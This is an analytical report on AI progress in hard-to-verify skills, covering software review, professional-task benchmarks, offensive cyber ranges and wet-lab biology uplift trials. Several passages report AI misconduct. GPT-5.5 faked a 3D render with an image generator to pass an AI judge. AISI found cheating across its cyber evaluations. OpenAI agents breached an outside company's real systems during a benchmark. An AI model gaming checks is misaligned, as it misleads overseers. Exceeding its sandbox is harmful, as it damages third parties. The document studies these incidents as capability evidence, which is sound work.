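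The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported fault. The maintainers were also inconsistent. When METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's score as a share of the human score. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the rate at which changes passed the tests.

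That is solid evidence of a gap, at least for an agent that gets one try. A human contributor would revise the change after the maintainer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the problems. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

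### Progress below the pass mark

The earlier example of successive models failing to reproduce an experiment but getting closer comes from a 2026 test of 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. Each model had three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate between AIs. In that experiment, two debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program, which sees only six pixels in total. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each picks its moves by searching ahead through possible games. The researcher who ran the test listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

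Almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed the pass/fail test. Most of GPT-5's attempts passed, as did all three of GPT-5.6's. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could define the program that recognises digits. GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the difficult parts. OpenAI's o1 built a real search in one of three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two debaters cooperate.

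One task shows that this can happen but not how common it is, and this task is a favourable case. The researcher chose it knowing that current models could do it, and nobody can yet draw the same curve for a task that models still fail. The 2018 paper already specified what to test and how, so the models needed little research taste. All 14 requirements concern whether the code does what the paper describes, so the task can be checked once somebody has written the list.

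The early attempts were also so poor that a scorer could have found almost no difference between them, and RL has the same problem when all eight attempts fail. A task may therefore look unverifiable partly because models are still bad at it. This counts against premise 1, since RL could begin to work on some tasks that seem out of reach today as models produce attempts worth comparing.

### Professional work that people judge

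Two benchmarks come closer to ordinary judgment because people compare a model's work with a professional's. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis describes 1,320 tasks from nine industries, written with professionals who average 14 years of experience. The model must produce the documents, slides or spreadsheets the job requires. At GDPval's launch, GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1, the leader, 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. In a later OpenAI table, GPT-5.5's work beat or tied the professional's on 84.9% of tasks.

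The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and paid $200 (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Three reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent's work was accepted on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all within a year of the benchmark's launch.

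GPT-5.5 matches professionals on 85% of tasks in GDPval and 6% in RLI, though human judges graded both. Judgment can't explain the whole gap, because GDPval asks for office documents, while many RLI projects need graphical software for 3D models or video, which AI agents still handle clumsily. Among the failed projects at RLI's launch, 36% had parts missing, 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 46% were of poor quality. Bad judgment would show up in that last group, but so would a lack of craft.

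Both trends are steep, although changes in the testing account for some of the rise on RLI. The budget for each project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one. Effort also matters on GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra gained 19 points over its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but lost about 45 rating points on an adapted version of GDPval. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with its predecessor's 45, so its rating may have fallen just because it stopped sooner. On AA-Briefcase, which uses projects of several weeks with thousands of source files, Astra's rating rose by about 90 points.

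Neither benchmark includes the tasks that are hardest to verify. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, and that RLI leaves out projects whose results take a long time to evaluate. A reviewer could judge whether the pump maker's memo looks as good as a consultant's, but not whether the company should buy its rival. Rapid progress on GDPval is therefore evidence that models are getting better at producing work experts approve of, but weaker evidence that they are making better decisions.

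Developers could try to turn such work into RL tasks by writing a rubric, a list of criteria like the 14 requirements, and having a model apply it. The Center for AI Safety tested a model as a judge, though not as a source of training rewards. It built an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work, then tuned the agent's pass mark to match human reviewers on four earlier models. The agent passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge that can't use the 3D software won't notice this sort of trick, so RL would reward it. But the agent ranked the models almost as people did, and the RL recipe described earlier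 needs only to know which attempts are better than others. Ranking eight attempts by the same model is probably harder than ranking a good model above a bad one, so it's unclear how far this helps.

### Whether the gap is closing

The case that the gap is widening comes mostly from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This more recent data conflicts with Greenblatt's impression in April that the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones was stable. But it covers only four months, and the tasks employees give an AI depend on what they expect it to manage.

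Progress on checkable skills seems to have sped up, too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic and found that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that its index covers easily verified tasks and so may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If progress on judgment hasn't sped up as well, the ratio is growing, but by the arithmetic above, that alone doesn't delay the day when judgment is good enough to be dangerous.

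METR has begun to test judgment directly. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are clear signs that models currently lag on work close to what safety researchers do.

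The evidence that AI is worse at hard-to-verify tasks is strong, but the evidence that it is improving more slowly on them is thin. AI improved as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, the maintainers' scores may or may not have risen more slowly, and OpenAI's figures suggest slower growth over a few months. GDPval and RLI show fast growth, but neither has a matching set of easy-to-verify tasks for comparison. RLI results also can't be converted to METR's time horizons, because models succeed about as often on projects that took the freelancer a long time as on short ones.

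A better comparison would score the same work by tests and by maintainers' review, over several generations of models, and measure the delay in months. Suppose models reach a 60% pass rate on the tests in January and 60% acceptance by maintainers in October, a delay of nine months. If the delay at 80% is five months, the lag is shrinking. The gap in percentage points on a single date is a less reliable measure, because test scores stop rising as they near 100%, and the gap then closes even if maintainers' acceptance rates improve no faster than before. The prompts, budgets and number of attempts would have to stay the same throughout, or better scaffolding could be mistaken for better judgment.

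METR's evaluation-design task could supply half of such a series if METR repeats it on later models and scores the designs more finely than useful or not useful. With only those two scores, the count of useful designs could stay at zero for years while the designs improved, just as the verdict on the debate experiment stayed the same despite improvements.

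## Offensive cyber skills

Of all the dangerous skills, breaking into computers is the most like repairing the date library, because the attacker usually wants something definite and can see at once whether an attempt worked. If checkable skills improve fastest, AI should have improved at hacking about as quickly as at programming, and it has. Any time bought by the lag in hard-to-verify skills would therefore have to come from the part of a damaging attack that is hard to score.

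### Why an attack checks itself

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that attackers can usually tell when an attack has worked. (This is Boyi Wei, not the Jason Wei of the verifier's law.) Someone who exploits a hole in a program gains access they shouldn't have or reads something hidden, and someone who breaks a code gets readable text. Attackers also have a financial reason to keep trying. The paper cites an estimate that ransomware alone moves over a billion dollars a year from victims to criminals, so attackers may find it worthwhile to pay for a very large number of attempts.

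*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on the same principle. It collects 898 known flaws from real software, including a browser component and the Linux kernel. The AI agent gets the program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission. Only a successful attack can reach a secret string, called a flag, which the agent submits for a program to check. The agent can reset the target to a clean state, so the benchmark meets all three of Karpathy's requirements for practice. Within two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, succeeded on 15. Switching on standard defences cut the success rates substantially but not to zero.

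Even here, checking whether an agent captured the flag isn't quite enough, because it can do so through a different, easier flaw. A second AI agent therefore reads the record of each attempt and judges whether it used the intended one. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test once broke into an outside company's real systems. Shortcuts are a nuisance for people who want to measure or train a particular skill, but a criminal can use any flaw that works, so attackers can verify success more easily than researchers can.

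Continuous reward looks like the most doubtful of Jason Wei's five conditions, since an agent either captures the flag or doesn't. But a long attack has stages that can be checked separately, such as reaching a second computer or gaining wider permissions. AISI divides an attack on its simulated network "The Last Ones" into 32 steps and counts how many a model completes. A developer could reward each completed step, so that eight failed attempts needn't all score zero.

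### How fast the cyber horizon has grown

AISI measures a cyber time horizon much as METR does for software, but at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump. The 8-month and 4.7-month figures are trend estimates made three months apart, so the difference between them doesn't mean that progress suddenly doubled in speed that winter.

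The trend is fairly stable. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizons are less certain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

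Scores at fixed levels of difficulty rose just as steeply. Success on apprentice-level tasks went from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science and technology department. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

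AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, so cyber and software skills have improved at about the same rate. The verifier's law predicts this, but a simpler possible explanation is that hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, and AI companies have spent heavily on making models good at code.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

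The tasks behind the time horizon test one skill at a time. A real intrusion combines many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 computers that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours to take over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

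That range was an easy target in several ways. The model started with access to the network, and the range's builders had arranged weaknesses into a chain leading to the goal. No one defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

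AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the test with the security company SpecterOps and published the results in December 2026. The test simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The models had to recover the stored password credential of one administrator in the research domain. They received this objective without hints, and nobody had planted a route to it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

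| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been revising its forecasts upwards all year.

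The model solved the range in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of that would be less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the model can reliably attack Zero Energy's network. But all the runs attacked that one network, so they tell us much less about how the model would do against other companies.

A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login credentials, but according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise". The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to fix the fault and test both starting positions.

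Other conditions favoured the models. There was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Some of those would give an attacker more openings, so a real company could be easier to attack in some respects and harder in others. The goal was only to recover one credential, which is far less than stealing a company's research or shutting it down.

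OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also off, which doesn't affect what the models can do but matters a great deal for who could get them to do it. The models were held back by having no internet access or human guidance, and AISI thinks that better scaffolding or larger budgets could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill on this range, but an attacker could achieve less against a company with an alert security team.

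### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, having rated earlier models no higher than "High". On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

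Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it assembled a test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test with far fewer tokens, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

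These are impressive results, but OpenAI has a lot of discretion over what counts as "many" and "hardened". The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Zero Energy, which came later, is better evidence for the second condition than anything OpenAI published in September, since the models had only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves.

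OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and plans to give defenders access later. When OpenAI tested requests meant to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to catch the rest.

### Were the experiments a sign of judgment?

On Zero Energy, AISI saw behaviour it had not seen on any earlier range. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. That sounds a lot like research taste, the kind of judgment that is supposed to be lagging. The models did this reliably, which counts against a single lucky guess as the explanation. They also found a route that expert reviewers had missed, although the reviewers were presumably examining a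 network without the router fault.

The setting made good taste less necessary, though, because a hypothesis about how a computer will respond is usually quick to test. The model can try something and read the reply. This is Greenblatt's first level, in which the AI can check itself as it works. A model with mediocre taste can test fifty ideas and keep the one that works, as long as each failure takes little time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, enough for a great many failed ideas.

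This reply could make premise 1 impossible to refute, if every success is taken to show that the task was checkable after all. A better test is to count how many ideas Astra tries before finding a good one. If it tries about as many as a human expert, it has something like an expert's taste, but if it tries a hundred times as many, it is making up for weaker taste with more attempts. The drop from 42.6 hours to 15.4 between the two Astra models doesn't settle the matter, since the newer one could have made fewer wrong turns or just taken them faster.

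On balance, Zero Energy weakens premise 1 a little and premise 3 a lot. It is some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to try, and much stronger evidence that easy trial and error can replace whatever judgment they lack when feedback is quick and nobody is watching. It provides little evidence about fields where an experiment takes a month and its result is open to interpretation.

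Attackers may not need original methods. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that in November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI had not invented new ways of attacking. In his view, the danger is that attackers can now find and exploit, far faster and on a far larger scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. He was talking about real networks, many of which are much easier targets than Zero Energy.

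### Stealth, targets and damage

Trial and error works poorly when a defender is watching. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own computer, but not a live company network, where accounts lock after repeated failures and the owners may start logging more activity. The attacker therefore has to practise elsewhere and then succeed on the live network in roughly one attempt.

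Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has 32 steps and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each action. An attacker who gets every step right on the first try stays unnoticed with probability 0.98³², or about 52%. One who needs ten tries per step takes 320 actions and stays unnoticed with probability 0.98³²⁰, or less than 0.2%. Real chances of detection aren't independent or equal from one action to the next, but an attacker facing watchful defenders still can't make up for poor judgment by making more attempts.

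Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have fitted easily into one night. Haigh also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

In Irregular's tests, stealth seems to have improved much less than other offensive skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection it scored 52%, up from 51%. This is the clearest sign of a lag within cyber, but it's unclear whether the difficulty of checking stealth caused it. Irregular could score evasion, and so could a developer who put an automatic detector into a training environment. A team of human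 defenders with their own habits is harder to reproduce. If they do nothing, the attacker can't tell whether they have missed the intrusion or are quietly following it.

Choosing a target can be easy or hard depending on what the attacker wants. The UK minister Liz Kendall wrote in an April open letter to business leaders that "Attackers go where defences are weakest", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. A machine can test whether a network is weak, and if a criminal wants a ransom, payment eventually and clearly shows that the attack worked. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe has to know other things that no benchmark measures, such as which system's failure would spread and how quickly people could work around it.

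The damage itself is the hardest part of an attack to rehearse. AISI's Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, and the newer one completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A range like this can test whether a model takes control of the equipment. How long a city would then go without electricity depends on engineers' improvisation, spare parts and the weather, so only a real disaster could fully test it, as with the reactor's emergency plan.

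An attacker could try to get round this by attacking many networks. At $168 for a median run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy. Some of those networks might matter a great deal, even if the attacker didn't know which. This is the most worrying argument against premise 2 in cyber, but the calculation overstates the attacker's chances. On real networks the attacker would need a way in from outside, some networks would have people watching, and defenders would learn from the first victims. Serious attacks can also fall well short of catastrophe. According to Engadget, a hack using AI left some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions down for days.

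### The open-weight lag

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra work only while OpenAI controls access to it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and strip out its refusals, and nobody can withdraw the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the strongest closed models from February on narrow cyber tasks. On the longer ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

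We'd expect the longer delay on ranges if sustained planning spread more slowly than individual skills. AISI treats the delay as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for lack of hacking skill or of persistence over a long task. Price is not an obstacle, since a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was also weaker on the ranges.

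If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they would match Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and forecasts comparable open-weight models at some point in 2027. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps, which began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also found it behind the leading American closed models on cyber. Still, a few months is the best available estimate of how long defenders have between seeing a capability in a closed model and facing it in an open model without safeguards, and the slow growth of AI judgment doesn't lengthen that period.

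### Can defenders check their work as easily?

Defenders have some of the same advantages. They can attack a copy of their own system, reset it as often as they like and ignore the risk of detection, so trial and error works even better for them. Once they have found a hole, they can test the repair by rerunning the attack that exposed it. The attack should now fail, while the program's other tests still pass, as in the date library.

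Frontier AI can already find security vulnerabilities. AISI pointed several frontier models at its own research platform, and all of them found problems worth fixing. One was a five-step attack path that AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed. Two UK government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

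An attacker can stop after finding one way in, and a successful attack proves that the hole exists. A defender never gets a signal that no holes are left, because a failed attack proves very little. Repairs are also hard to score. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

The slowest part comes after discovery, when people have to decide which findings matter, review the patches and install them without breaking anything. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, says that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". The pilot had to filter out low-confidence findings so that they didn't overwhelm the reviewers. False alarms can also overwhelm people watching a live network. If a monitor checks a million harmless events and ten hostile ones a day, and wrongly flags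 one in a thousand of the harmless events, its operators get about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

Acting on an alarm takes judgment too. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in places such as hospitals, the wrong defensive action can do as much harm as the attack. His company sells security products, but his point is sound. Someone who disconnects a hospital's records system because they suspect an attack may never learn whether they were right.

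Finding and repairing vulnerabilities is therefore about as easy to check as exploiting them, and AI should speed up both. Deciding what to fix first and when to shut something down is harder to check, and getting thousands of organisations to install a patch takes time however good the AI is. The NCSC now wants them to patch exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect those they can't patch or monitor. It also advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, which removes them as targets without anyone having to find their vulnerabilities first.

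## Biological weapons and the wet lab

AI's lag in hard-to-verify skills has the best chance of buying time in biology, because much of the work of making a biological weapon has to be done in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids, cells and living organisms. A hacker usually learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, but someone growing cells may wait days and, if the cells die, has to work out which of many steps went wrong. The rest of the work on a weapon happens on a computer, where AI has improved quickly, as the verifier's law predicts.

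### Biology on a computer

Biologists use computers to read genetic sequences, look up methods, plan experiments and diagnose failures. For these tasks, an expert can often write the right answer in advance, and a program can then score a model's attempts in seconds. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own.

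New designs are harder to check because somebody has to build them to find out if they work. According to the Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped compose complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. The researchers could learn this only by making the viruses and testing them on bacteria.

High scores matter for weapons if the AI gives uplift, meaning that people do better at a task with it than with the other resources they could use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift among 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the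 internet. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one long coding task, either with AI or with only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), not the share of right answers. If a novice without AI is right 5% of the time, the odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or about 18% accuracy. The study reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so it roughly tripled. That is still a large effect, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given both groups the published paper that the task was based on, which probably left less for AI to add.

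On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. Novices were also far too confident. With AI, those who reported complete confidence in an answer were right about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can waste weeks of work.

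### The Active Site trial

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to those novices, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A researcher who recalls this result in a post for METR (2026) followed it up with the non-profit Active Site, testing whether such skill helps beginners at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

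Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

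The tasks represented skills that someone would need to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that no participant made anything dangerous. Three of the five tasks formed the "core" sequence. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results. The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

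| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the trial's main outcome, and only four people with AI and five without succeeded. Different luck for two participants could have reversed the order. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI cut the success rate by about a quarter, to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

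The researchers planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore good evidence against the large increase they had planned for, but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

The intermediate steps do suggest a benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, on average, at keeping cells alive. The pass/fail results did not show some of this progress, as was also true for the models that got closer and closer to reproducing the debate experiment.

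Most forecasters expected higher success rates than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 8% and 16%. After forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change seems about right, because the trial tested only part of what an attacker would have to do.

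The laboratory tasks had clear measures of success, since a machine could count the living cells and a sequencing company could report within 24 hours whether the DNA was right. But each attempt took time and labour. People who succeeded at assembling DNA typically needed two attempts, and they had eight weeks to make them. An AI agent attacking a computer network can try fifty ideas in an evening. Brute force is therefore a much poorer substitute for judgment in the lab than it was on the Zero Energy network, which makes premise 3 stronger in biology than in cyber.

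### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

The low success rates in the trial could be due to the novices' lack of manual skill or to poor advice from the AI. The difference matters because developers can quickly improve advice that has a known right answer, while people still need about as long as ever to learn manual skills through practice.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. But 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it seemed to have requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill. To check this, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation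 RAND. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by what they used in their final attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 33 used the right pieces of DNA, but four of those people used a method that couldn't work with them. Of the 29 who had a chance of success, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part "could be as high as 41%", compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding.

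The words "as high as" matter because the 29 were not a random sample. People who found the right combination were probably more careful or persistent than the others, and would have done better at the bench anyway. Using the final attempt also pushes the rate up. Someone might use the right pieces, spoil the reaction with poor technique, conclude that the pieces were wrong and switch to others. The recoding counts that person among those with the wrong pieces, while every success counts as a final attempt with the right combination.

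The hands-on success rate among all 60 people would lie roughly between 20% and 41%. The low end assumes that none of the other 31 would have succeeded even with good advice, and the high end assumes that they were as capable as the 29. The sample is also small, so a standard 95% interval for the 29 alone runs from about 26% to 59%.

Even at the optimistic limit, few novices would have completed all three core tasks. Good advice would have raised the number who assembled the DNA from 12 to about 25. In the trial, 4 of those 12 also completed the other two core tasks. If the same third of the 25 had done so, about 8 of the 77 (11%) would have completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (7%) in the internet group. A trial of this size couldn't reliably distinguish those rates.

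The chain from 60 to 29 to 12 also describes only the AI group, so it doesn't show how much AI helped. About 14 people in the internet group assembled the DNA correctly. If 34 people in that group had used a combination that could work, their hands-on success rate would also be 41%, and the AI's advice would have been slightly worse than a web search. If only 20 had, the AI's advice was better, but the internet group was more successful at the bench. Settling this would require recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way, by researchers who don't know who succeeded.

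The reanalysis best supports a narrower point, that much of the failure happened before manual skill mattered. Choosing the right pieces from a list is a computational problem with a definite answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hurt participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. Part of the trial's reassuring result therefore came from the models' weakness at a skill that can be checked, and that weakness has already shrunk.

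### Newer models and the developers' thresholds

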